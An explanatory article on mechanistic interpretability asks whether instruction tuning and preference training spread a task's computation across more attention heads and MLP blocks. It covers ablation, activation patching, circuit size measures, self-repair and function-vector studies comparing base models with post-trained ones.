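# Does instruction tuning and preference training spread task computation across more components?

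## What does post-training change, and what counts as a component?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train it in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, answers in a preferred style and declines some requests.

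Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to trace behaviours like these to particular parts of the network. It is an open question whether post-training makes a task that the base model performs with a few parts depend on many. An engineer can inspect, edit, or monitor at runtime the parts that produce a behaviour, such as refusing a dangerous request, if there are only a few of them. If hundreds of parts each contribute a little, removing one changes little, and monitoring a handful misses most of the computation. People mostly use post-trained language models, but researchers made many of the early maps of components using small pretrained models. Those maps are a poor guide to post-trained models if post-training redistributes the computation.

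### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual way of describing their internals. The network first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model family described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), the list has 4,096 entries. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector that the network keeps at each token position. The stream passes through a stack of layers, each made of an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Each block takes the stream as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. The stream at any depth therefore equals the original token vector plus everything that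 earlier blocks have added.

An attention block consists of several attention heads that run in parallel and move information between positions. For each token, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, takes the weighted mix of their vectors, multiplies it by a matrix and adds the result to the vector at the current position. In the prompt "The capital of Egypt is", a head could put most of its weight on "Egypt" and so carry information about the country to the last word, where the model has to produce the answer. Elhage and colleagues showed that the heads in a block contribute independently and additively, so it makes sense to count and test them individually.

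An MLP block works on one position at a time and contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function. The result scales a fixed vector, which the block adds to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix, the unembedding, converts the stream at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

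Since every block only adds to the stream and the unembedding is linear, the prediction itself splits into a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it in essence as

logits = (token vector + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs) × unembedding matrix

so that each head and each MLP block has its own direct contribution to the score of, say, "Cairo". The formula treats the network's rescaling steps as constants. It also leaves out indirect effects: a head in layer 5 may add nothing to the score of "Cairo" and still be essential, because a neuron in layer 20 depends on what that head put into the stream. Finding those effects takes an intervention.

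A component is any part of the network that an experimenter can intervene on separately. OLMo 2 7B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and an MLP block of 11,008 neurons, for a total of 1,024 heads, 32 MLP blocks and about 352,000 neurons. How concentrated a task appears depends on which unit is counted. A task that depends on a single MLP block is fully concentrated at the level of blocks, but it may use thousands of neurons inside that block. Another possible unit is a direction in the residual stream or in a block's output, taken from the dictionary of directions that a sparse autoencoder learns.

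### What each stage of training optimizes

Pretraining adjusts the weights, the network's billions of trainable numbers, to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the text. OLMo 2 7B was pretrained on about 3.9 trillion tokens, over 95% of them from the web. Walsh and colleagues then added a short mid-training stage on 50 billion tokens of selected text, about a sixth of which came from FLAN, a collection of instruction data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the next generation of the family, whose mid-training data included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the models for post-training. A "base" model is therefore one that has not been post-trained, though it may already have trained on instructions, and comparing it with a post-trained model may miss changes caused by the mid-training data.

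Post-training usually has three stages. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published a complete recipe for them in *Tülu 3*, and OLMo 2 follows it closely.

Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), comes first. Developers collect prompts with good responses, about 939,000 in both Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, and train the model to predict the response from the prompt. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the text is different and uses a chat format with markers around each turn.

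Preference training follows, and it uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt from a pool of models and had GPT-4o rate each from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the best average became the preferred one, and a lower-rated response became the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then maximizes, on average over the pairs,

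log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The expression grows when the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under π₀. Training can therefore increase it just by making the rejected response less likely. Tülu 3 uses a variant that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response, to offset a bias toward long answers.

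In the last stage, online reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, which are scored, and an algorithm such as PPO or GRPO adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the model near its starting point. In the older form, the scores come from a reward model, a second network that developers train on preference pairs. Lambert and colleagues replaced the reward model in their final stage with a checker, which gives a response to a mathematics problem or a precisely worded instruction 10 points if it passes and 0 otherwise. Tülu 3's DPO stage trains on a fixed set of texts, many of them written by other models, while online reinforcement learning trains on the model's own current outputs. That difference alone is a reason to treat the two separately when asking what training did to the components.

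### Why a checkpoint at every stage helps

Many developers who publish weights release only the base model and the finished one. Comparing the two can show that a head has become more important, but not whether instruction tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning caused the change. Lambert and colleagues released weights after instruction tuning (SFT), after preference training (DPO) and after the final stage, at three sizes, all built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. OLMo 2 comes with the same series of checkpoints and its pretraining data. If a head matters for naming capitals in the DPO checkpoint but not in the SFT checkpoint, the change happened during preference training.

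A DPO checkpoint has already been through SFT, so the comparison shows what DPO does to an instruction-tuned model, which need not be what it would do to a base model. Newer releases loosen this constraint a little. For Olmo 3's RL-Zero line, the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Its other two lines, Think and Instruct, go through the same three stages on different data, and Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used them in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* to separate the training method from the training data. The two lines are not fully independent, since Instruct starts from Think's SFT checkpoint. Apertus 1.5 8B, one of the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), has a different order of stages, with reinforcement learning before DPO. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) extends stage-by-stage release to a mixture-of-experts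 model, in which only 2.8 billion of 16 billion parameters are active for any one token. The individual experts in such a model would be another natural unit to count.

### Ablation, activation patching and circuits

One example of a task is mapping a country to its capital, which Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) use in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* A prompt can set this task with an instruction ("Map a country to its capital city") or with worked examples (Japan to Tokyo, Chile to Santiago).

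A competent model completes the prompt "The capital of Egypt is" with "Cairo". An experimenter can ablate a head by running the model on this prompt again with the head's output fixed at zero, or at its average over many texts, and then measure how far the logit of "Cairo" falls. A large fall means that the model needed the head, but it doesn't show what for, because ablation removes everything the head carries at once. The head might carry the fact that the country is Egypt, that the question concerns a capital, or just that the text is in English.

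Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a method that applies directly here. An experimenter runs the model on "The capital of Japan is" and saves its internal activations. They then run it on "The capital of Egypt is", replace one head's output with the saved value from the Japan run, and check whether the model's answer shifts from "Cairo" toward "Tokyo". They repeat this for every head. The two prompts differ only in the country, so the heads that cause a shift are those that handle which country it is. Patching from "The currency of Egypt is" would instead pick out heads that handle which attribute is being asked for. The saved activation can also come from a different model, so an experimenter can insert a post-trained model's head output into its base model.

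The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Putting the wrong country's activation into a run on the right prompt tests whether a component is necessary, and putting the right activation into a run on the wrong prompt tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda use a small logical example to show that the two tests can disagree. If either of two heads can supply the country, corrupting only one changes nothing, so each appears unnecessary, yet restoring either one brings the answer back.

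Papers use "ablation" and "patching" loosely. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts patching as a kind of ablation, while *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes patching with zeros, averages or values from another input. The choice of replacement value can affect the measured result. Below, ablation means removing a component's contribution, and activation patching means replacing an activation with one from another input or another model.

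Researchers assemble a circuit from many such tests. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, define a circuit as a small part of the network, consisting of components and the links between them, that can do a task nearly as well as the whole model or at least recover much of its performance. The nodes are usually heads and MLP blocks, and an edge means that one component takes in what another has added to the residual stream. An automated search can start at the output and work backwards, testing which incoming edges matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues stress that the definition depends on the method, since a different graph, rule for keeping edges or measure of performance can yield a different circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda add that researchers typically do not claim to have found the smallest circuit. A larger circuit in a post-trained model is therefore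 not by itself evidence that the task has spread.

### Four meanings of "spread"

Suppose that in a base model, ablating head A lowers the logit of "Cairo" by 8, ablating head B lowers it by 2, and ablating any other head doesn't change it. Post-training could spread this computation in at least four ways.

More components could take part. For example, heads A and B could still have effects of 8 and 2, while heads C and D, which had no effect before, now have effects of 1 each. Alternatively, the effects could become more even across the same components, so that A and B have effects of 5 each.

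The model could also acquire more backups. Suppose ablating A now reduces performance by only 3, because C makes up the remaining 5. Ablating C alone has no effect, and ablating both reduces performance by the full 8. In a survey that ablates one head at a time, A would seem less important and the effects more evenly spread, although A does exactly what it did before when nothing is ablated. Only ablating heads together can distinguish added backup from a real change in A's role.

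Finally, the computation could depend on more layers. A task that relied on two heads in neighbouring layers might come to rely on two heads far apart and an MLP block between them. The number of heads would be the same, but the computation would span more of the network's depth.

These are different problems for someone who wants to control the behaviour. If more components are involved, there are more to monitor. If their effects are evenly spread, there is no main component to target. Backup components can compensate for an edit to head A, even when monitoring head A is still useful. If the computation spans many layers, an intervention at one layer may come too late for some steps and too early for others.

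### Changed weights, changed activations, changed causal roles

Studies of post-training also measure different things, which are easy to confuse. The simplest comparison subtracts the base model's weights from the post-trained model's. Training that updates the whole network might move nearly every weight a little without affecting how the model names capitals. The size of the movement is also weak evidence of its effect on a task. Walsh and colleagues pretrained OLMo 2 7B with a learning rate, which scales each update, that peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁴. For DPO they used 10⁻⁶, which is 300 times lower. But small updates can still matter if they are in a direction that the task depends on.

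A change in activations means that a component's output differs between the base and post-trained models on the same prompt. The output can differ even if the component's weights are identical, because training has altered the earlier layers that supply its input. If the experimenter puts the prompt in a chat format for the post-trained model but not for the base model, that alone will change the activations. A head can also produce a stronger signal than before without any later component using it.

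A component's causal role has changed if intervening on it has a different effect on the answer after post-training. This can happen even when the component's weights and output stay the same, because a later block has started or stopped depending on that output. Testing whether post-training spreads a computation therefore requires comparing causal roles, using the same intervention on the same prompts in the models before and after post-training.

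## How can the spread of a computation be measured?

Suppose an experimenter ablates every attention head in a model, one at a time, and records how much each ablation lowers the score of the right answer. This gives a list of effects, e₁, e₂ and so on, with 1,024 entries for OLMo 2 7B. Repeating the ablations on the post-trained version of the model gives a second list. To decide whether post-training spread the computation across more heads, the experimenter has to summarize each list as a number or a curve, and the usual summaries can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of models.

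### Ablation curves and smallest circuits

One way to measure spread is to ablate heads cumulatively. The experimenter ranks the heads by effect, ablates the top head, then the top two, then the top three, and plots the remaining performance against k, the number of heads removed. A steep early drop means the task depends on a few heads. A second curve, for randomly chosen heads, serves as a baseline, because removing forty heads of any kind does some damage. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) plots both curves up to half of all the heads in the model and averages over several random selections at each k. *Representations in Motion* (2026) patches heads instead of ablating them. Patching a handful of top-ranked heads recovered most of the effect on the model's answers, while patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*,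 reduces the curve to a single number, heads-to-80%, which is the number of heads that must be ablated to cause 80% damage to the task.

A circuit search works from the other side and looks for the fewest components that are enough. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, define circuit size as

M_τ = min { |S| : μ_S > τ }

where S is a set of heads and μ_S is its success rate. To measure the success rate, they run the model on one prompt but give the heads in S, at the last token, the outputs they had on another prompt with a different answer. The intervention succeeds if the model now prefers the other prompt's answer. With τ at 0.9, M_τ is the size of the smallest set that succeeds on more than 90% of prompts.

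Nobody can test every set in a large model, since 1,024 heads form about 178 million sets of three. Researchers usually search greedily instead, adding whichever component helps most at each step. This gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest sufficient set. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran a greedy search on Pythia-1B, a research model with 154 public pretraining checkpoints. The model had to predict the next closing bracket in a string of nested brackets. Starting from an ablated model, they restored heads and MLP blocks until it regained 80% of the original logit difference between the right closing bracket and a wrong one. This took 24 of the model's 144 components at step 1,000 of pretraining, 22 at step 4,000, 16 at step 16,000, 17 at step 32,000 and 13 at the end.

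On this measure, pretraining concentrated the task in fewer components. A difference of one component means little in a greedy search, but a fall from 24 to 13 is substantial. The model was also getting better at brackets, so the target of 80% of its logit difference changed between checkpoints. The same problem arises when a base model is weaker at a task than its post-trained version.

### Effective numbers, and how a stronger signal can pass for a wider one

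Other measures use the list of single-component effects directly. The participation ratio is the square of the summed effects, divided by the sum of the squared effects:

PR = (|e₁| + |e₂| + …)² / (e₁² + e₂² + …)

The participation ratio gives an effective number of components. Four heads with effects of 0.25 each have a ratio of 1 / 0.25 = 4, where the denominator is the sum of the squared effects. Heads with effects of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 have the same total effect but a ratio of 1 / 0.42, or about 2.4, because one head accounts for most of the total.

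Entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ = |eᵢ| / Σ|eⱼ| is each component's share of the total. It is zero when one component has the whole total and largest when all components have equal shares. Its exponential, exp(H), is another effective number of components, equal to 3.0 for the uneven heads and 4 for the equal ones.

Kurtosis measures how much a distribution depends on outliers. It is the mean of (eᵢ − ē)⁴ divided by the square of the mean of (eᵢ − ē)², where eᵢ is the effect of component i and ē is the average effect. If one head out of 1,024 matters and the rest do nothing, the kurtosis is about 1,022. If 100 heads matter equally and the rest do nothing, it is about 8. A fall in kurtosis therefore suggests that the computation has spread, but not reliably, because kurtosis is also about 1,022 when 1,023 heads matter equally and one does nothing. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances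 Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) applies entropy and kurtosis to the edges between components, before and after reinforcement learning.

The simplest measure is the number of components whose effect exceeds some threshold. The table compares this count with the other measures on the four-head example. Its last row assumes that ablating heads together has an effect equal to the sum of their individual effects.

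| Measure | Effects 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | The same effects doubled | Four effects of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Effective number from entropy | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4 |
| Heads with an effect above 0.15 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Heads that make up 80% of the total | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Doubling every effect leaves the participation ratio at 2.4 but raises the number of heads above the threshold from two to four, the same count as for the equal heads. A post-trained model with larger logit differences can therefore seem to use more heads even when it uses the same heads in the same proportions. Dividing each effect by the model's total logit difference, or setting the threshold as a share of the largest effect, removes this problem.

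One weakness of the ratios is that they treat long tails differently. If one head has an effect of 1 and a hundred heads have effects of 0.01 each, half the total effect is in the tail. The participation ratio is then about 4, while the effective number from entropy is 20. Neither is wrong, but reporting only one of them involves a choice about how much small effects should count.

Noise is a more serious problem, because measured effects are never exactly zero. If one head has an effect of 1 and the other 1,023 have no real effect but a measurement error of 0.01 each, the participation ratio is 114. With half the error, it is about 36. A base model with a small logit difference has a lower signal-to-noise ratio, so its computation can look more spread out than it is. Post-training can then seem to concentrate a task just by strengthening the signal. This error is in the opposite direction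 from the one that affects counts.

Some components push the model away from the right answer, so ablating them improves performance. Ji and colleagues found this for the last three MLP blocks in Pythia-1B. If the experimenter adds up signed effects, helpful and harmful components cancel in the numerator and the ratio shrinks. Changing the last effect in the example from 0.1 to −0.1 would lower the ratio from 2.4 to 1.5. Using absolute values avoids the cancellation but mixes helpful and harmful components, which are better reported separately. None of these numbers measures how far apart the components are in the network. To measure that, the experimenter can add up the effects within each layer and apply the same formulas to the layer totals.

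### Estimating many effects with gradients

Ablating 1,024 heads one by one is feasible. Testing edges is much more expensive, because OLMo 2 7B has over half a million pairs of heads and MLP blocks in which one can take in the other's output. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, made this affordable with edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each intervention from a gradient. For an edge from component u to component v,

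effect ≈ (a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · ∂L/∂xᵥ

Here aᵤ is the output of u on the original prompt, and a′ᵤ is its output on an altered prompt. To estimate an ablation, a′ᵤ is instead set to zero or an average. L is the quantity of interest, such as a logit difference, and xᵥ is the input to v. The gradient ∂L/∂xᵥ is the rate at which L changes with xᵥ. Multiplying it by the change in u's output estimates how much L would change if v received the altered output. Running the model once on each prompt gives all the outputs, and one backward pass gives all the gradients, so the number of passes does not grow with the number of edges. Syed and colleagues found that, on average across their tasks, this method recovered known circuits more accurately than the earlier automated methods.

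To measure circuit size, *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) sorts the edges by these scores and runs a binary search for the smallest set that reaches a target level of performance. Indirect object identification is a standard task in this field, in which the model must complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom sent a letter to" with the name that has appeared only once.

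A gradient can misestimate the effect of an ablation because it describes small changes and an ablation is a large one. Suppose L equals a component's output until the output reaches 1, and stays at 1 above that. If the output is 2, the gradient is 0, so the estimated effect of removing the component is also 0. Removing it would in fact lower L by 1. The version with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points on the straight line between the two activations. Here the gradient is 1 along half the line and 0 along the other half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the change of 2 gives the correct effect of 1.

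This matters for post-training because confident models are closer to such ceilings. If L is the probability p of the right answer of two options, its gradient with respect to the logit difference is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at p = 0.6 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. A plain gradient estimate would make every component of the more confident model look about 24 times less important. Using the logit difference as L avoids that particular distortion.

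### Self-repair hides important components

Researchers call it self-repair when backups make up part of the loss, as head C did in the Cairo example. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, in GPT-2 small, an early model with 144 heads. On the name-completion task, three heads write the correct name into the residual stream. Ablating all three lowers the logit difference between the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating the three together with those eight does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

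A list of single effects understates the main heads here and gives the backups almost nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component for any score that looks at components one at a time in the intact model, gradient scores included. Their remedy, conditional co-ablation, measures each candidate u twice, with a chosen set S of main components present and with S removed:

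score(u) = size(z_S − z_{S and u}) − size(z₀ − z_u)

where z₀ is the intact model's logits, the other subscripts list what has been ablated, and "size" measures how much the change alters the output probabilities. Head C would get a high score, since ablating it costs 5 only once head A is gone. On GPT-2 small the method ranked the eight known backups above other heads with an accuracy of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score from the intact model reached 0.665, and EAP-IG reached 0.581. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not expose the backups (0.40), so the method depends on knowing the main components already.

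Redundancy can also change during training while the model's behaviour stays almost the same. Ji and colleagues followed the eight attention heads in Pythia-1B's first layer. At step 32,000, ablating each head separately lowered the logit difference by a total of 0.08, while ablating all eight together lowered it by 2.80. At the end of pretraining, the separate effects totalled 1.33 and the joint effect was 1.56. The intact model's logit difference was 3.55 at step 32,000 and 3.54 at the end. The group's importance would therefore appear to have grown 17-fold if measured by ablating heads one at a time, although its joint effect had nearly halved.

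The reason models compensate for removed components, an effect called self-repair, has been unclear. In 2024 Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair and concluded that it was noisy and probably had no single explanation. They traced part of it to normalization. The network rescales the residual stream, so removing one large contribution can enlarge the rest. Another part came from a few late MLP neurons that counteract an earlier head's output and do so less when that head is removed.

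Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is a common rule after all. They gave four instruction-tuned models true and false statements that differed only in the fact asserted, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, carried between 53 and 57% of the verdict. They then set the core to a range of values and measured how much other neurons and directions contributed. They express the core's value as a dose λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value for the statement, at λ = −1 it has its value for the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. Within that range, the contribution E of a later component follows a straight line:

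E = own + γλ

"Own" is the part of a component's contribution that does not depend on the core, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the core. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. For example, if own = 1 and γ = −3, the component contributes −2 in the intact model, opposing the verdict. It contributes +1 when the core's signal is cancelled and +4 when the signal is reversed. The component follows the same rule in all three cases, even though it looks like a backup that has switched on. Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between, with R² from 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that was checked.

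### Did post-training create the backups?

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the base versions of all four models, using the same components, the same prompts without a chat template, and statement pairs that the models answered correctly. They found that the backups already existed in the base models. In Gemma 2, 11 components opposed the verdict in both the base and instruction-tuned versions, and all 11 switched to supporting it in both when the core's signal was reversed strongly enough. All six such components in Mistral did the same. In Llama 3, the four components examined also responded in both versions, although two of them did not clearly oppose the verdict until after instruction tuning.

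| Model family | Statement pairs | Size of the whole verdict, base and instruct | Lost margin restored by backups, base | Lost margin restored by backups, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 240 | 2.0 and 8.4 | not given | not given |
| Gemma 2 9B | 535 | 2.8 and 9.8 | 11–13% | 6–9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 470 | 6.2 and 18.9 | 22–27% | 9–10% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 423 | 1.8 and 12.4 | 24–25% | 8–11% |

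The verdict was three to seven times as large in the instruct models as in the base models. Many backups also contributed more after tuning. Mistral's strongest backup, for example, went from 1.65 in the base model to 3.00 in the instruct model. But these contributions grew less than the verdict did, so in Gemma, Qwen and Mistral the backups restored a smaller share of what the intervention destroyed. Counting components above a fixed threshold would have suggested that backup increased after post-training, even though its share fell in these three models.

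This is fairly good evidence that post-training doesn't generally add redundancy, but it covers only one true-or-false task, measured at a single token. Ahmad and colleagues also identified the core and the backups in the instruct models, then looked for the same ones in the base models. They would have missed any backup that only the base model uses, so the base shares may be too low. They report no shares for Llama. Fine-tuning on a single narrow task can increase self-repair.

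### Other ways to get a misleading difference

The same type of ablation can disturb a base model and its post-trained version unequally. Ahmad and colleagues show that the strength of the disturbance from setting a neuron to zero depends on the neuron's usual values. If a neuron's value is 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, then setting it to zero on a true statement corresponds to λ = −2, a stronger disturbance than swapping in the value for the opposite statement (λ = −1). If post-training moves those values to 3.5 and 0.5, zero corresponds to λ = −1.3, so the same ablation disturbs the base model more. Replacing an output with its average is gentler, but it measures only the effect of the part that varies between inputs. When Ji and colleagues set the eight first-layer heads to zero at the end of pretraining, the logit difference on artificial bracket strings fell by 50%. Replacing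 their outputs with the average for each position lowered it by 3.9%, so most of what these heads supplied on that task was the same for every string.

Chat templates are harder to deal with. They add tokens that heads can attend to and move the position at which the model answers. Ahmad and colleagues gave both models plain text, which ensures that any difference comes from the weights but tests the post-trained model in a format its users rarely use. Giving each model its usual format mixes the effect of training with the effect of the prompt.

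When models differ in accuracy, researchers can test each model on the facts it knows or test both on the facts they share. Venkatesh did both for Pythia-6.9B. Causing 80% damage required ablating four heads on 357 facts that this model answered correctly, but 93 heads on 84 easier facts that all three Pythia sizes knew. A base model tested on its own correct answers and a post-trained model tested on a longer list could therefore differ as much because of the facts used.

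The circuits found by a search can also differ when the underlying computation is the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 sequence-copying circuits from five Pythia models, using tokens of different frequencies. The circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger, and repeated searches with the same kind of tokens gave different circuits. But the edges specific to one circuit also worked for tokens of other frequencies, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The same tests did detect a real difference in small models trained to follow two separate rules, so finding none in the Pythia models is evidence that the computation is shared. Evaluating a circuit with every outgoing edge of its selected components, instead of only the edges found by the search, raised its apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage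 points.

The choice of search method can affect which components appear in a circuit more than the choice of task does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared EAP-IG with another attribution method, relevance patching, on six tasks and five models. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Ablating a task's own EAP-IG circuit hurt that task only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks, so these circuits consisted largely of components that every task needs. Circuits of individual neurons were much more task-specific, with a difference of 29.4 points, but on average less than 4% of the neurons in one example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. If each prompt uses a few neurons but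 different prompts use different ones, averaging the effects over prompts before computing a participation ratio will make a concentrated computation look spread. Computing the ratio for each prompt and then averaging avoids this.

Even with a fixed method, circuit size varies. He and colleagues examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m that differed only in their random seed and reached 91 to 99% accuracy on the name-completion task. At a threshold of 0.9, two runs needed one head, four needed two, three needed three, and in the remaining run the smallest set they found had five. They also compared neighbouring pretraining checkpoints whose accuracy differed by less than two points, on four tasks, and the size changed in 106 of 161 cases. The size varies because of the threshold, since a head that succeeds on 91% of prompts counts as a complete circuit but one that succeeds on 89% must be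 combined with another. Small samples add errors. With 100 prompts, the usual estimate accepted claims about circuit size that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time, and with 2,000 prompts it did so 16% of the time.

Architecture can produce even larger differences. Venkatesh compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the vectors that determine where they attend and what they copy. Pythia-1.4B needed 50 ablations to lose 80% of its accuracy on the shared facts, and Qwen2.5-1.5B needed one. For copying repeated sequences, the numbers were 22 and 6. Venkatesh attributes the gap mainly to the attention design but acknowledges that the training data, tokenizer and training recipe also differ. The ablations also differ in size, because disabling one shared set of vectors in Qwen2.5-1.5B affects six heads. The single ablation that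 destroyed factual recall was in the first layer, where it may have damaged much more than recall. These results show that comparing a base model from one family with an instruct model from another cannot isolate the effect of tuning, but they do not establish that grouped-query attention concentrates computation.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test starts with consecutive checkpoints of one model, for example the last base checkpoint and the SFT checkpoint trained from it. Both checkpoints should get every prompt as both plain text and chat. If the post-trained checkpoint's computation is more spread out in both formats, training is the likely cause. If the difference appears only when each checkpoint gets its usual format, the prompt format may explain it.

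The main analysis should use items that both models answer correctly, grouped by the size of the logit difference, and the experimenter should report how many items this excludes. Swapping in activations from a matched prompt with the opposite answer is a safer intervention than setting outputs to zero, because it makes the size of the change the same relative to each model's own signals. The experimenter should report effects both in raw logits and as a share of each model's logit difference. Intervening on random components of the same number and type can give an estimate of the noise, which the experimenter should account for before computing any effective number of components. An ablation curve, a participation ratio and an entropy for each prompt are more convincing together than a circuit size at one threshold.

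The search for important components has to be run separately in the base model and the post-trained model, because a list made from one will miss components that only the other uses. Each circuit should then be tested in the other model. If the larger circuit from the post-trained model and the smaller one from the base model work equally well in both, the difference in size came from the search. Ablating the most important components together, and repeating conditional co-ablation in both models, shows whether the backup components have also changed.

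The comparison also depends on knowing how much these measures vary without post-training. Repeating the search, using other random seeds and comparing neighbouring pretraining checkpoints of equal accuracy show this variation. If base models of equal ability already differ by two or three heads, a difference of two heads after post-training is not evidence that the task has spread.

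## Do instructed tasks use more attention heads after instruction tuning?

Two studies come close to making this comparison for tasks stated as instructions in the prompt. Davidson and colleagues measured how much each attention head helps a model perform an instructed task, in base models and their post-trained versions. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, counted the heads whose outputs decode into a word for the task, such as "cities" when the model has to name a capital. On most tasks the count is higher after instruction tuning. The heads' causal effects also grow, but these effects don't clearly become more evenly shared across heads, so a stronger signal explains the results at least as well as a wider spread.

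### Building a function vector

A function vector is a single vector that makes a model perform a task when added to the residual stream. Todd and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 for tasks set by worked examples, and Davidson and colleagues extended it to instructions. For the capitals task, Davidson and colleagues run the model on 100 prompts that it answers correctly, each giving the instruction and then a country, and average each head's output at the last token. Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one country and leaves mainly what the prompts share, which is the task.

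The next step needs prompts that don't reveal the task. For worked examples, the experimenters shuffle the answers, so Japan might be paired with Santiago. They replace instructions with other text of about the same length and probability: random tokens, fragments of Wikipedia articles, or instructions for other tasks. Substitutes for "Country to capital city correlation" included "A major German defensive position" and "English to German dictionary lookup".

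They then run the model on an uninformative prompt, replace one head's output with the average from the first step, and record how much more likely the right answer becomes:

score(head) = P(right answer, with the head's output replaced) − P(right answer, with nothing replaced)

This is activation patching used as a test of sufficiency. A head scores highly if its average output on the capitals task pushes the model toward "Cairo" even though nothing in the prompt mentions capitals. After scoring every head on every task, the experimenters average the scores over tasks and keep the 20 best heads. A task's function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task, so the vectors for capitals and antonyms use the same 20 heads but different outputs.

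Each vector was tested on a prompt that contains only the country. Adding the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

The study tests base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B on about 50 short tasks, including translation, antonyms and choosing an item from a list. It also tests OLMo 2 after SFT and after DPO. Every model received the prompts as plain text in the same question-and-answer format, so differences between versions come from the weights. Because the number of heads is fixed at 20 in advance, the study can show how strong the best heads are compared with the rest and how well 20 of them perform a task, but not how many heads the task uses.

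### Instructions and worked examples use mostly different heads

Only 7 heads in Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B are among the top 20 for both instructions and examples. Both numbers are the same before and after post-training. Davidson and colleagues also found that the shared heads' outputs on instructions and on examples are no more similar in the post-trained models.

Post-training did change where the instruction heads are. In the base models, the heads that rank in the top 20 only for instructions are on average several layers deeper than the heads for examples. In the post-trained models, the two groups are at almost the same depth. Davidson and colleagues conclude that post-training leaves the heads for examples largely as they were and adds another way of working out the task from an instruction. The move to earlier layers shows that different heads became important, but not that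 more heads did, because the top 20 always contains 20 heads.

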